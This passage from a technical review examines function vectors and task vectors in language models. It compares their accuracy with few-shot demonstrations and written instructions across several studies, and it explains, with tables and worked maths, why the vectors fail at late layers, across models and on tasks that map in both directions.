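| Model and tasks | Bare query | Bare query + vector | Shuffled | Shuffled + vector |
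|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, 6 tasks | 5.5% | 57.5% | 39.1% | 90.8% |
| GPT-NeoX, 6 tasks | 6.7% | 57.1% | 32.5% | 90.7% |
| Llama 2 70B, 6 tasks | 8.2% | 83.8% | 52.3% | 96.5% |
| GPT-J, 34 more tasks | not given | 46.1% | not given | 80.4% |
| Llama 2 70B, 34 more tasks | not given | 74.2% | not given | 93.0% |

These percentages cover only queries that the model had already answered correctly with ten demonstrations, so few-shot accuracy was 100% by construction. The 57.5% for GPT-J is the share of those queries that the model also answered correctly with the vector in place of the demonstrations.

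Suppose, with invented numbers, that GPT-J answers 160 of 200 queries correctly with demonstrations, and that the vector gets 92 of those 160 right. Its accuracy on the filtered set is 92/160, or 57.5%. If the vector also gets 8 of the other 40 right, its accuracy on the full set is 100/200, or 50%, and its recovery is 50% divided by 80%, or 62.5%. Filtering can make accuracy look higher than it is, but it can't inflate recovery, because the filter discards any query that the vector gets right and the demonstrations get wrong. When Todd and colleagues repeated the GPT-J tests without the filter, accuracy dropped slightly on a few tasks and otherwise stayed about the same.

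Results vary widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. In another set of GPT-J results, the scores were 83% for naming capitals, 71% for capitalizing, 48% for antonyms, 47% for plurals, 45% for French and 20% for past tenses. On four other tasks, including synonyms and the sentiment of movie reviews, the vector had little effect at any layer.

The results with shuffled prompts are much better, but those prompts are no shorter than ordinary few-shot prompts. They do help show what the vector lacks, because even a prompt with the capitals shuffled shows the format and the kind of answer required. With the vector, GPT-J reached 91% on shuffled prompts and 58% on prompts without demonstrations. Part of the gap arises because the model gets more answers right without the vector when it sees shuffled demonstrations. But the gap is also consistent with patching's tendency to miss heads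 that encode only the kind of answer.

### Task vectors on 18 tasks

Hendel and colleagues tested three LLaMA models, three Pythia models and GPT-J, which range from 2.8 to 30 billion parameters. Their 18 tasks covered letters and lists, translation, grammar and factual knowledge. With task vectors, the models kept around 80 to 90% of their few-shot accuracy, while with the query alone they reached only 10 to 20%.

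Across the 18 published results for LLaMA 13B, average accuracy is 15% with the bare query, 79% with the task vector and 87% with demonstrations, so the vector achieves 91% of the accuracy that demonstrations do. The vector did slightly better than demonstrations on a few tasks, such as "next letter", where it reached 100% against 94%.

Results were much weaker for other combinations of model and task. In GPT-J, the vector for converting letters to lowercase reached 46%, compared with 100% for demonstrations. In the smallest Pythia model, English-to-Spanish translation fell from 76% with demonstrations to 26% with the vector.

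The two papers don't show that task vectors work better than function vectors, because the papers used different tasks and only Hendel and colleagues tuned the layer. A comparison needs to test both vectors on the same models and questions, as later studies do.

Both papers tested few of the things a user would want to do with a vector. Hendel and colleagues used only tasks with one-token answers and listed arithmetic reasoning among the harder problems they had not studied. Todd and colleagues allowed longer answers in their main tests but checked only the first token, so if the correct answer were "San José", the model would be marked correct for producing "San". Neither paper measured the computing time saved or compared the vector with a short written instruction.

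Later work has only partly filled these gaps. *AlgoTrace* (2025) injected vectors for steps in a reasoning process, such as proposing a new path, and found that they generally worked best slightly before the middle layer at a strength slightly above 1. The new-path vector increased the number of proposed paths by 58%, but this does not necessarily mean the answers improved. In 2026, Wang and colleagues still evaluated short mappings by the next token the model predicted. They left open-ended generation and long algorithmic tasks, which they described as closer to real applications, to future work.

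### Why adding a whole hidden state works poorly

Before selecting attention heads, Todd and colleagues tried adding GPT-J's averaged few-shot hidden state to that of a query without demonstrations, but this reached only 9.5% accuracy across the six tasks. Hendel and colleagues got good results from a whole hidden state in the same model by replacing the query's hidden state instead of adding to it.

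Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*, offer a convincing explanation for much of this. The hidden states of a language model are not spread evenly around zero. They all share a large offset in roughly the same direction, whatever the text. The average over many few-shot prompts is therefore approximately

$$\bar{h} \approx c f + b$$

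where $f$ is the direction that represents the task, $c$ is its average strength and $b$ is the common offset. Averaging removes most of what is specific to each prompt, but it can't remove $b$, which is present in every one. The hidden state for "Kenya →" already contains $b$, so adding $\bar{h}$ doubles it.

An invented example with three numbers illustrates the problem. The first is the offset, the second holds information about the query, and the third holds the task.

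| Hidden state at the arrow | Offset | Query | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Kenya →" alone | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| Average over few-shot prompts | 10 | 0 | 3 |
| After adding the average | 20 | 2 | 3 |
| After adding the average minus the offset | 10 | 2 | 3 |
| After replacing the state with the average | 10 | 0 | 3 |

The model rescales a hidden state before each layer reads it, so the relative sizes of its parts matter more than their absolute sizes. Doubling the offset roughly halves the weight of everything else. Replacing the arrow's hidden state leaves the offset at its normal size. This erases the query from that state, but later attention heads can retrieve the query again from the "Kenya" token.

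To test the explanation, Jorgensen and colleagues estimated $b$ by averaging hidden states over a sample of training text and subtracted it from $\bar{h}$. On the same six tasks with GPT-J, accuracy at layer 15 rose from 29.2% with the raw average to 45.7% after the correction. Most of the gain came from the capitals and French tasks, and the other four improved slightly. *Steering Large Language Models using Conceptors* (2024) explains the offset the same way and applies the same correction. Adler and colleagues' finding that deviations from a head's usual output work better than raw averages looks like a related effect in single heads.

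The choice of layer also explains part of the poor result. The raw average reached 29.2% at layer 15, about three times the 9.5% that Todd and colleagues reported at layer 9. Layer 9, about a third of the way through GPT-J, suits function vectors but is apparently too early for an averaged hidden state.

Yang and colleagues describe a task vector in a way that makes the connection between adding and replacing exact. They define it as the difference between the few-shot hidden state and the zero-shot one, and add that:

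$$h_{\text{zero}} + (h_{\text{few}} - h_{\text{zero}}) = h_{\text{few}}$$

Replacing a hidden state is therefore the same as adding the new state minus the original. The subtraction cancels the offset and anything else the two states share. It also cancels the model's interpretation of the bare query, which might be that "Kenya →" should be followed by a currency. Adding the average minus the offset leaves that interpretation in place, where it can interfere with the task. This may be one reason the corrected average still works less well than replacement.

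Adding the same raw average to shuffled prompts raised GPT-J's accuracy from 39.1% to 79.5%, even though the offset should have doubled there as well. An oversized offset seems to do much less damage when the prompt already establishes the format and the kind of answer.

### Why late injection fails

In every model Todd and colleagues tested, function vectors worked best in the early and middle layers and had almost no effect near the end. In Llama 2 70B, accuracy fell sharply after layer 48 of 80. The largest models had the highest accuracy at earlier layers and the steepest drop.

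The vector fails when injected at late layers, which suggests that other parts of the model must act on it and that those parts have already run by then. If the vector simply pointed towards the right answer, it should work as well from the last layer as from the ninth.

*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) tested Gemma 2 2B on completing a sequence by repeating either its first item (the pattern ABA) or its second (ABB). Adding a function vector at layer 12, with a strength of 25, raised accuracy on ABA queries without demonstrations from 1% to 86%. A random vector of the same length gave 0.5%. The function vector supplied the rule, but the model still needed nine retrieval heads, which fetch the item that the rule selects, to apply it. Disabling these heads reduced accuracy with the function vector to 13%. On ABB, the vector raised accuracy from 11% to 89%, and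 disabling the same heads reduced it to 29%.

Replacing the hidden state causes another problem at late layers, where the arrow in "Chile →" has probably begun to represent "Santiago". Copying that state into the Kenya prompt would carry "Santiago" over with it, leaving few layers to bring in information from "Kenya" and correct the answer.

*Steerable but Not Decodable* measured how many layers a model takes to convert the task into an answer. It used the logit lens, which converts an intermediate hidden state into word probabilities as though it were the final one. For capitals in an instruction-tuned Llama model, the best layer for injection was around layer 5, but the answer was not readable with the logit lens until layer 30. For past tenses, the gap was about ten layers.

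Yang and colleagues found that vectors trained directly on labelled examples kept some of their effect when injected at late layers, where function vectors and task vectors failed. The late vectors decoded into words related to the task's answers, while the early ones decoded into unrelated words. A late vector apparently has to favor the answers directly, because too few layers remain to compute them.

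Todd and colleagues inferred from the failure of injection at late layers that function vectors trigger nonlinear computation in the middle layers. The failure alone doesn't establish this, because the middle layers might instead apply a fixed linear transformation to the vector, such as a rotation towards the answer words. Injecting the vector after those layers would then fail in the same way.

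Yang and colleagues found evidence for the linear account. They fitted a single matrix to describe how later layers transform a vector trained on movie-review sentiment. A vector constructed from that matrix performed about as well as the original at most layers. But sentiment has only two possible answers, so making the words "positive" and "negative" more likely, whatever the review, may be most of what the task requires. Naming capitals is a harder case because each country has a different answer.

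### What the vector contributes

There is direct evidence that the effect of the capitals vector depends on the query. Todd and colleagues recorded which tokens gained most in probability when they added this vector to GPT-J. For South Africa, the largest gain went to "Pret", the start of "Pretoria", followed by the beginnings of other South African place names. The log probability of "Pret" rose by 4.7, a roughly 110-fold increase in probability. For Syria, the largest gain went to "Damascus". These results are hard to explain if the vector changes the output in the same way for every query, because the same tokens would then have gained most in both cases. These are only a few examples, though, not a systematic test.

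Decoding the vector directly into words gives a different list: "Moscow", "Bangkok", "Paris", "London" and "Madrid". These are all capitals, so the vector contains information about the kind of answer. To test whether it contained anything else, Todd and colleagues built new vectors that favored the same 100 words in the same proportions. The new capitals vector reached 58% accuracy, compared with 83% for the original. For antonyms, accuracy fell from 48% to 5%. Matching the whole vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens raised accuracy on antonyms to 40% but lowered it on capitals to 29%. The favored words therefore explain only part of a function vector's effect.

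Antonyms also rule out a simpler explanation, which comes from older work on word embeddings (the vectors that represent individual words). In some embeddings, adding a fixed offset to a country's vector gives approximately the vector of its capital. Suppose that a fixed offset $u$ turned each word into its opposite:

$$\text{big} + u = \text{small}, \qquad \text{small} + u = \text{big}$$

Substituting the first equation into the second gives $2u = 0$, so $u$ would have to be zero and "big" would equal "small". Yet a single function vector produces antonyms in both directions. The same argument applies to any task that eventually returns to its starting point. With a "next item" vector added, GPT-J answered "Monday" for Sunday, "January" for December and "a" for z.

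Hendel and colleagues formulate the broader claim as a division of labor:

$$T([S, x]) \approx f(x; \theta(S))$$

$T$ is the model's normal output for demonstrations $S$ and query $x$. The early layers compress the demonstrations into a vector $\theta(S)$, and the later layers apply this vector to the query as a function $f$, without using the demonstrations again.

If $\theta$ represents the task, it should also depend little on which demonstrations produced it. Hendel and colleagues tested this by making 50 vectors per task in LLaMA 7B, each from different demonstrations and a different dummy query. Vectors for the same task were closer to one another than to those for other tasks, and each task formed a distinct cluster. The accuracy lost in the replacement experiments suggests that the division is only approximate, and that in a normal few-shot run the later layers may still use information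 from the demonstrations that a single hidden state doesn't hold.

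## How accurate the vectors are compared with few-shot prompts

The two original papers used different tasks and scoring, so their results can't be compared directly. Three later studies tested both kinds of vector and few-shot prompts on the same questions. On average, few-shot prompts did best in all three, task vectors came second, and function vectors scored much lower.

### What a fair comparison needs

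A fair comparison uses the same model for the vector and the few-shot prompt, and scores both on every test query, including those the model gets wrong with demonstrations. It also gives both methods the same labelled data, which studies rarely do. A ten-shot prompt uses ten labelled pairs, while the standard function vector is averaged over 100 such prompts, and choosing an injection layer can take more labelled queries. A user with the same labels could write a longer few-shot prompt or choose better demonstrations.

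Researchers should tune each method's settings on questions that they leave out of the final score. The task is also easier if they compare only the probabilities of a few permitted labels, because a model that can write anything has to produce the right kind of answer as well as the correct one.

The vectors should also be compared with written instructions, which likewise remove the need for demonstrations. A query with neither instructions nor demonstrations is a weaker baseline, and accuracy on it depends heavily on arbitrary details such as prompt layout. When Park and colleagues tried five layouts on the same 57 tasks, Llama-3.1-8B's zero-shot accuracy ranged from 4.2% to 15.0%, while its ten-shot accuracy stayed between 76.8% and 77.8%.

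Recovery, the vector's accuracy divided by few-shot accuracy, can also mislead. In tests by Kwon, Choi and Sohn (2026), in *Distributional Alignment as a Criterion for Designing Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, Llama-3.1-8B scored 63.5% without demonstrations and 82.7% with them. A vector of zeros, which does nothing, would have a recovery of 77%. When zero-shot accuracy is this high, it is more informative to ask how much of the demonstrations' benefit the vector captures:

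$$G = \frac{A_{\text{vector}} - A_{\text{zero-shot}}}{A_{\text{few-shot}} - A_{\text{zero-shot}}}$$

Here $A$ is accuracy. The share $G$ is 0% for a vector that leaves accuracy unchanged, 100% for one that raises it as much as the demonstrations do, and negative for one that lowers it.

Accuracy doesn't show whether a vector leads the model to the same predictions as the demonstrations would. Kwon and colleagues therefore compare the two sets of probabilities directly:

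$$d = \mathbb{E}_x\left[ D_{\text{KL}}\big(P_{\text{few-shot}}(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, P_{\text{vector}}(\cdot \mid x)\big) \right]$$

Each $P$ gives the model's probabilities for the permitted labels on a query $x$. $D_{\text{KL}}$, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is zero when the two distributions match and positive when they differ. The researchers drew 20 random sets of demonstrations for each of four datasets and built vectors from them. A lower $d$ usually went with higher accuracy, and most of the correlations were below −0.6. $d$ therefore mostly agrees with accuracy, and computing it requires no labels for the test queries.

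### Accuracy in three comparisons

Park and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B on 57 short tasks from Todd and colleagues' public collection. In 29 of them, the answer is not in the prompt, such as when naming a country's capital. In the other 28, the model picks something out of the prompt, such as the only animal in a list. They added three harder benchmarks: ANLI, in which the model judges whether one statement follows from another; MMLU-Pro, which has multiple-choice exam questions; and BIG-Bench Hard, which has reasoning tasks. The prompts had no instructions, and an output counted as correct only if it began with the full answer.

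In October 2026, Ding and colleagues tested five older models on the 18 tasks that Hendel and colleagues had used. The models were GPT-J, LLaMA 7B and three sizes of Pythia. Each task had up to 256 training queries, 64 development queries and 200 test queries. They used the development queries to choose the injection layer for both vectors.

Kwon and colleagues used eight text-classification datasets, including ones for news topics, review sentiment and hate speech. They gave the model about 30 demonstrations, divided equally among the labels, and compared only the probabilities of the permitted labels. They used 32 labelled examples to choose the injection layers.

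| Test | Zero-shot | Few-shot | Function vector | Task vector | $G$, function vector | $G$, task vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues, 57 short tasks | 9.9% | 76.8% | 33.2% | 59.1% | 35% | 74% |
| Park and colleagues, ANLI | 0.0% | 44.0% | 0.0% | 33.2% | 0% | 75% |
| Park and colleagues, MMLU-Pro | 18.0% | 36.5% | 1.1% | 31.6% | −91% | 74% |
| Park and colleagues, BIG-Bench Hard | 16.4% | 47.2% | 17.8% | 42.0% | 5% | 83% |
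| Ding and colleagues, 18 short tasks | 12.5% | 90.8% | 48.2% | 75.8% | 46% | 81% |
| Kwon and colleagues, 8 classification sets | 63.5% | 82.7% | 66.8% | 70.8% | 17% | 38% |

The few-shot column is based on 10 demonstrations for Park and colleagues, 15 for Ding and colleagues, and about 30 for Kwon and colleagues. The row for Ding and colleagues averages over their five models, and all other rows are for Llama-3.1-8B.

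Other researchers have reproduced the original result for task vectors quite closely. On the 18 short tasks, they measured a recovery of 83%, within the range of 80 to 90% that Hendel and colleagues had reported.

Ding and colleagues also measured accuracy with fewer demonstrations. Average accuracy was 64.3% with one demonstration and 86.8% with five. The function vector did worse than one demonstration in every model, by about 20 points or more in the three Pythia models and by 7 to 8 points in GPT-J and LLaMA 7B. The task vector beat one demonstration in every model but never matched five. A demonstration on these tasks can be as short as "France->Paris", so adding one lengthens the prompt only slightly and helps more than the function vector does.

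The function vector's worst result was on MMLU-Pro, where it reduced accuracy from 18.0% to 1.1%. The model could often produce a valid choice without the vector, and injecting it apparently disrupted this.

Ding and colleagues also tested task vectors in Idefics2-8B, a model that accepts images, on five datasets of visual questions and image classification. With the vectors, average accuracy stayed near the zero-shot level of 70.6%. Four demonstrations in the prompt gave a slightly lower average, 69.7%, so the demonstrations had no benefit on average for the vectors to reproduce.

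### The answer format and the task itself

On ANLI, Llama-3.1-8B scored zero without demonstrations or a vector and 33.2% with the task vector, with almost no variation between runs. A model that always gave the same label would score about 33%, because the benchmark's three labels are about equally common. The task vector probably led the model to answer with one of the permitted labels but didn't help it choose which one. The model scored zero without the vector because the prompt didn't specify the labels, and the function vector didn't supply them either.

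Similarly, the task vector may succeed on MMLU-Pro and BIG-Bench Hard partly because it conveys how to write the answer. Multiple-choice demonstrations show the model this format, and a vector can pass it on without helping the model reason. A high $G$ on these benchmarks is therefore weak evidence that the vector carries anything specific to the subject.

Kwon and colleagues removed the effect of format by considering only the permitted labels, and both kinds of vector then captured much less of the demonstrations' benefit. Across their five models, function vectors captured 3% to 17% of it and task vectors 35% to 43%.

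These averages can depend heavily on one dataset. In Llama-3.1-8B, about three quarters of the function vector's total gain came from TREC, a dataset for classifying questions by the type of answer they need. Accuracy rose from 49.4% to 69.1% on TREC, but by no more than 2.4 points on any of the other seven datasets.

| Dataset (Llama-3.1-8B) | Zero-shot | Few-shot | Function vector | Task vector |
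|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC (type of question) | 49.4% | 79.1% | 69.1% | 66.5% |
| DBPedia (type of thing described) | 69.0% | 97.7% | 69.4% | 83.2% |
| SST-5 (five grades of sentiment) | 25.6% | 48.3% | 26.2% | 34.8% |
| Subj (objective or subjective) | 59.2% | 86.0% | 59.5% | 61.1% |

The task vector failed most clearly on Subj, where it raised accuracy by two points, compared with 27 for demonstrations. One plausible reason is that the words "objective" and "subjective" don't specify how the people who labelled the data distinguished the two classes. Demonstrations give the model examples of that distinction, and a single vector may not preserve that detail.

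This also suggests why word-mapping tasks, such as capitals and antonyms, make both vectors look better than they are. The model has already learned that Nairobi is the capital of Kenya and only needs an indication of which fact about Kenya to give. The query alone doesn't provide one, so zero-shot accuracy is close to zero and almost any information about the task produces a large gain. For the translation and grammar tasks, Ding and colleagues also kept only pairs with a one-token answer, so the vector didn't have to guide the model through a longer output.

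More demonstrations didn't improve the vectors' classification accuracy. When Kwon and colleagues went from 10 demonstrations to 50, few-shot accuracy in Llama-3.1-8B rose from 81.8% to 85.0%, while function vectors stayed between 66% and 67% and task vectors between 69% and 71%. The model therefore learned something from the extra demonstrations that the vectors didn't capture, although Wang and colleagues had suggested that later demonstrations mostly repeat what earlier ones contribute. Giving the vector methods 256 labelled training queries helped only a little, raising accuracy to 67.0% for function vectors and 72.3% for task vectors.

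A regression test shows what happens when the model can't already know the task. Kwon and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B 30 demonstrations of a randomly chosen rule

$$y = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2 + \dots + w_6 x_6$$

and asked it to predict $y$ for new inputs. They drew every $w_i$ and $x_i$ independently, with mean 0 and variance 1, so always answering zero would give an average squared error of 6. The error was 3.97 with demonstrations, 5.23 with the function vector and 5.97 with the task vector. The task vector was thus about as useful as always answering zero. The function vector did somewhat better, reversing the usual order. These results fit the idea that the vectors mainly select skills the model already has, although the model didn't learn the rule very well from the demonstrations either.

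### How far to trust these comparisons

All three groups were proposing new methods, and in the same tables those methods come much closer to few-shot accuracy or exceed it. The researchers therefore had less reason to get the best accuracy from the original vectors.

Some of the three groups' choices put function vectors at a disadvantage. For function vectors, Park and colleagues used the settings that Todd and colleagues had chosen for Llama 2 7B, because Llama-3.1-8B has the same number of layers and heads. But for task vectors, they tried every layer on validation questions. Kwon and colleagues used only the top ten heads, fewer than Todd and colleagues had used for the same Llama 2 models. None of the three groups describes a search over the strength of the function vector, which later work often raised well above 1.

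Better tuning would probably narrow the gap between the two vectors but not close it. When Ding and colleagues chose a layer for each task with both methods, the task vector still led by 28 points. A plausible reason is that a whole hidden state includes information about the answer format, which patching tends to miss when it selects heads. However, the two vectors did about equally well in Yang and colleagues' tests of Llama-3.1-8B.

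The vector methods had more labelled data than the few-shot prompts. Ding and colleagues gave them up to 256 training queries and 64 development queries per task, while the longest few-shot prompt had 15 demonstrations. Kwon and colleagues allowed 32 labelled examples for choosing the layer, in addition to the demonstrations. If the few-shot prompts had used all those labels, the vectors would probably have fallen further behind.

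A vector can match a few-shot prompt and still be inaccurate, because few-shot prompts do poorly on some tasks. Park and colleagues report that Mistral-7B, given ten demonstrations, picked the alphabetically last of five words only 18.6% of the time, slightly below the 20% expected from guessing.

The average over the 18 short tasks also weights the tasks unequally, because Ding and colleagues pooled all the test queries. French-to-English translation, with 200 queries, counts far more than converting a letter to uppercase, with about a dozen. Pooling prevents a tiny test set from strongly affecting the average, but it makes the average hard to compare with those Hendel and colleagues reported.

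Less of the evidence comes from researchers who aren't proposing a competing vector. Da Silva and colleagues tested 36 models and found that the vectors' effectiveness varied widely among them, so results from Llama-3.1-8B alone may not hold for other models.

### Written instructions

None of the three comparisons included a written instruction as an alternative on the text tasks. *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on this, using 50 of Todd and colleagues' tasks and 12 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters.

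To get the instructions, they showed demonstrations to a much larger model, Llama-3.1-405B, and asked it to write prompts that would help a smaller model do the task. Most of the short ones had 16 tokens or fewer, such as "Map country names to their capitals". For each model and task, they kept the five instructions that worked best on training questions. The table shows results for five of the models. "Instruct" marks versions that their developers trained further to follow instructions. The others are base models.

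| Model | Zero-shot | Ten-shot | Average of five instructions | Best instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 12.8% | 74.0% | 58.2% | 65.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.8% | 82.1% | 76.7% | 82.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 7.7% | 84.6% | 85.1% | 88.7% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 16.9% | 72.9% | 82.4% | 85.7% |
| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct | 14.7% | 77.4% | 83.6% | 87.0% |

The best of the five instructions beat ten demonstrations in nine of the 12 models, and the average of the five did so in six. The average is the safer guide because a user might not find the best instruction.

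These results weaken the case for the vectors as a practical tool. In the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, the average instruction reached 93% of ten-shot accuracy. On Park and colleagues' similar set of tasks, in the same model, the task vector reached 77% and the function vector 43%. The two studies differ somewhat in their tasks and scoring, but hardly enough to explain such a large gap. A 16-token instruction is also much shorter than a ten-shot prompt, and it works for customers who can only send text to a company's server.

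The comparison favors instructions in some ways. Davidson and colleagues used labelled data to select them from a large pool, so a hastily written instruction might do worse. They also left out a few classification tasks, such as sorting news stories, because the generated instructions often failed to specify the answer format. A person could fix that by listing the labels, but some tasks are hard to describe in words.

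Instructions did much worse in the base version of Llama 2 7B, averaging 16 points below ten demonstrations. Many early experiments used base models of that generation or older, so vectors may have looked like a better replacement for demonstrations in 2023 than they do with models that follow instructions well.

A vector could still be useful if it improved a prompt that already had an instruction. Kwon and colleagues' results are only a rough guide to whether it would. Their prompts included cues such as "Review:" and "Sentiment:", and they considered only the permitted labels as answers, which together provided much of the information in an instruction. Function vectors added little there, while task vectors added about 5 to 11 points on average, depending on the model.

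### Function vectors made from instructions

Davidson and colleagues built function vectors from instructed prompts, mainly to find out whether instructions and demonstrations lead a model to represent a task in the same way.

The patching step needs an uninformative prompt, but an instruction has no labels to shuffle. The uninformative prompt therefore replaced the instruction with one of three kinds of text of about the same length and probability: tokens sampled from the model, passages from Wikipedia, or instructions for other tasks. Each head's scores were averaged over the three kinds, and the top 20 heads were kept. The rest of the procedure was the same as for demonstrations.

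In the best models, these vectors raised zero-shot accuracy from below 20% to above 50%. The instructions themselves did far better, averaging 83% in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and 85% in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Since the vector saves only a few tokens, it's hard to see when anyone would accept that loss of accuracy. The vectors were also clearly less effective in base models. Llama-3.1-8B did especially badly, partly because its instruction vectors worked best when injected at layer 15 rather than the usual layer 11.

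Davidson and colleagues found that adding the vectors from demonstrations and instructions together at the same layer worked better than adding either one alone, except in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B. In some models, adding the same vector twice worked about as well, so part of the gain came from a stronger injection. Doubling matched the combination less often when the researchers used the best layer for each model, or when they tested a vector on the kind of prompt it didn't come from. The two vectors therefore probably contain different information, but the researchers didn't measure how much of the gain comes from that difference.

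The two kinds of vector also came mostly from different heads. The top 20 heads for demonstrations and the top 20 for instructions had seven in common in each of the two 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 models, and four in each of the two 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 models. Random selections would share fewer than one on average, so chance is unlikely to explain the overlap. The average effect of the top heads for demonstrations was two to five times that of the top heads for instructions. This suggests that a model spreads the information from an instruction over more heads, which would make it harder to capture by adding up the outputs of only 20.

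To test how interchangeable the heads are, Davidson and colleagues built mixed vectors, using heads chosen with one kind of prompt (instructions or demonstrations) and average outputs from the other. All performed worse than the ordinary vectors. Combining instruction heads with demonstration outputs usually worked better than the reverse. The heads that matter for instructions thus seem to play a minor part in learning from demonstrations, while the main heads for demonstrations are less useful for following instructions.

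Instruction vectors worked much better in models trained to follow instructions. In OLMo 2, whose developers released a version from each stage of training, the vectors improved after fine-tuning on example responses and again after training on preferences between responses. The final stage of reinforcement learning had little effect. Davidson and colleagues also injected vectors from instruction-tuned models into the corresponding base models. This worked poorly in the Llama 3.2 models, but in Llama 2 7B, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo 2 it brought accuracy close to what the vectors achieved in the tuned models. Those base models could evidently use a good task representation, even though they were worse at forming one from an instruction.

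## Failures across models, tasks and prompt formats

Most results so far come from a few models and short tasks posed in one prompt format. When researchers vary the model, the task or the format, the vectors often stop working. Better settings can fix some of these failures, but others probably come from compressing a whole task into one vector.

### Models where the vectors have little effect

Da Silva and colleagues tested function vectors in 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. They tested task vectors in the same models, except for Gemma 2 and OLMo 2. Their 11 tasks were antonyms, past tenses, capital cities, and translation in both directions between English and four other languages. They measured recovery at the vector's best layer, relative to accuracy with five demonstrations. The table shows the share of model-task combinations that reached each level of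 recovery.

| Method | 50% recovery | 75% recovery | 90% recovery | 100% recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function vector, default settings | 47% | 37% | 20% | 12% |
| Function vector, after a search | 76% | 68% | 52% | 28% |
| Task vector | 69% | 54% | 35% | 16% |

The default function vectors had a strength of 1 and contained 2 or 16 heads, or 2 or 64 in models with more than 14 billion parameters. The search combined every layer with these values:

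- Number of heads: 2, 16, 32, 64, 128, 256, 512 and 1,024
- Strength: 0.5, 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64

In a model with 32 layers, this gives up to 2,048 settings. The researchers scored each setting on the same 50 word pairs and kept the best. With 50 pairs, an accuracy of 70% has a standard error of about 6.5 points, so the best score among 2,048 settings is probably due in part to luck.

A default number of attention heads can fail badly because the number a function vector needs varies by model and task. Mistral-7B v0.3's function vector for capital cities had no useful effect until it included 128 of the model's 1,024 heads, and accuracy kept rising up to 512. GPT-J came close to its best result on the same task with only two heads. Translation out of English needed more heads than the other tasks, typically 64 or 128, and many models did poorly on it even then.

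Da Silva and colleagues conclude that function vectors rest on a flawed assumption, which they call localization: that a small set of heads holds the information needed for in-context learning. The Mistral result is good evidence against localization in that model. But in their own table, tuning through the search raised the share of combinations with at least 90% recovery from 20% to 52%, removing about 40% of the failures at that level. Injecting a vector built from half of a model's heads also takes no more work than injecting one built from ten, because each is a single vector.

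But tuning requires labelled questions, and in 24% of the combinations, even the best setting recovered less than half of the accuracy that five demonstrations gave.

It's hard to predict which models will fail. Da Silva and colleagues compared models by number of layers and heads, vocabulary size, context length and other design choices, but found no pattern that explained the differences in performance. In the task-vector tests, all seven models with at least 13 billion parameters did reasonably well. Further training of base models, such as instruction tuning, improved the average result for function vectors but made task vectors less effective. The best layer also varied widely. Task vectors often performed well at their best layer but poorly on average across layers, so a poor choice of layer can hide an effective vector.

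*Steerable but Not Decodable* tested 12 tasks on six models, using the best layer and strength for each, and found similar gaps between models. Function vectors reached 82 to 98% accuracy on past tenses and 85 to 100% on plurals across all six models. But accuracy at naming a word's category was 9% in a base Llama model and 90% in a base Gemma model. Accuracy at capitalizing a word was 41 to 87% in the Llama and Gemma models and 3 to 9% in the Mistral models.

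In the same tests, the vectors worked best on tasks the model already did fairly well without them. Within each model, zero-shot accuracy correlated with accuracy after injection (0.72 to 0.87). This fits the idea that the vectors redirect existing skills. However, accuracy after injection includes questions the model would have answered correctly anyway, so part of the correlation is automatic.

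### The vector as one combined demonstration

The vectors work poorly on some tasks even in models where they usually work well. In *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation for one group of these tasks. They conjecture that an injected task vector works like a single demonstration that blends the original ones. Instead of "France → Paris, Japan → Tokyo, Peru → Lima", the model would get one pair, with a mixture of the countries as input and a mixture of the capitals as output. The ICLR 2026 version of the paper more loosely describes a single demonstration distilled from the originals.

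Wang and colleagues found that a function vector is close to a weighted sum of vectors from individual demonstrations. This supports the blending part of the conjecture, but it doesn't show that later layers process the result as a demonstration.

Dong and colleagues rely mainly on a simplified transformer with linear attention, which omits the usual step of turning attention scores into weights that sum to one. They trained small versions on regression problems. The theory predicts that the hidden states at the arrows become weighted sums of the demonstrations, and the trained models' weights closely matched this prediction. Injecting such a state worked about as well as giving the model one demonstration, although they tested this only on rules simple enough for one demonstration to express.

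In these models, a layer's prediction for a query $x$ has the form

$$\hat{y} = W'x, \qquad W' \propto \sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i x_i^{\top}$$

where $x_i$ and $y_i$ are the vectors for the input and output of demonstration $i$. Each term $y_i x_i^{\top}$ is a matrix that returns $y_i$, scaled by how well the query matches $x_i$. With several demonstrations, different queries can therefore produce different outputs. Blending them with weights $\beta_i$ leaves a single term:

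$$W' \propto \bar{y}\,\bar{x}^{\top}, \qquad \bar{x} = \sum_i \beta_i x_i, \qquad \bar{y} = \sum_i \beta_i y_i$$

A matrix like this has rank one, which means that every output is a multiple of the same vector $\bar{y}$, whatever the query.

### Mappings that run in both directions

This limit matters most when a task has to work in both directions. Suppose the task is to switch a letter's case, and let $(1, 0)$ stand for "a" and $(0, 1)$ for "A". The demonstrations are "a → A" and "A → a". If the model keeps them separate, the sum is

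$$W' = \begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1 & 0\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0 & 1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0 & 1\\1 & 0\end{pmatrix}$$

which turns each letter into the other, as it should.

Blending the demonstrations with equal weights of ½ makes both $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$ equal to $(½, ½)$. Either query then gives $(¼, ¼)$, an even mixture of "a" and "A", because the blend has lost the information about which case to use.

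Unequal weights don't help. With ¾ on "a → A" and ¼ on "A → a", the blended input is $(¾, ¼)$ and the blended output is $(¼, ¾)$. The query "a" gives $(3/16, 9/16)$ and the query "A" gives $(1/16, 3/16)$. In both results the entry for "A" is three times the entry for "a", so the model answers "A" to both queries, which is wrong for the query "A".

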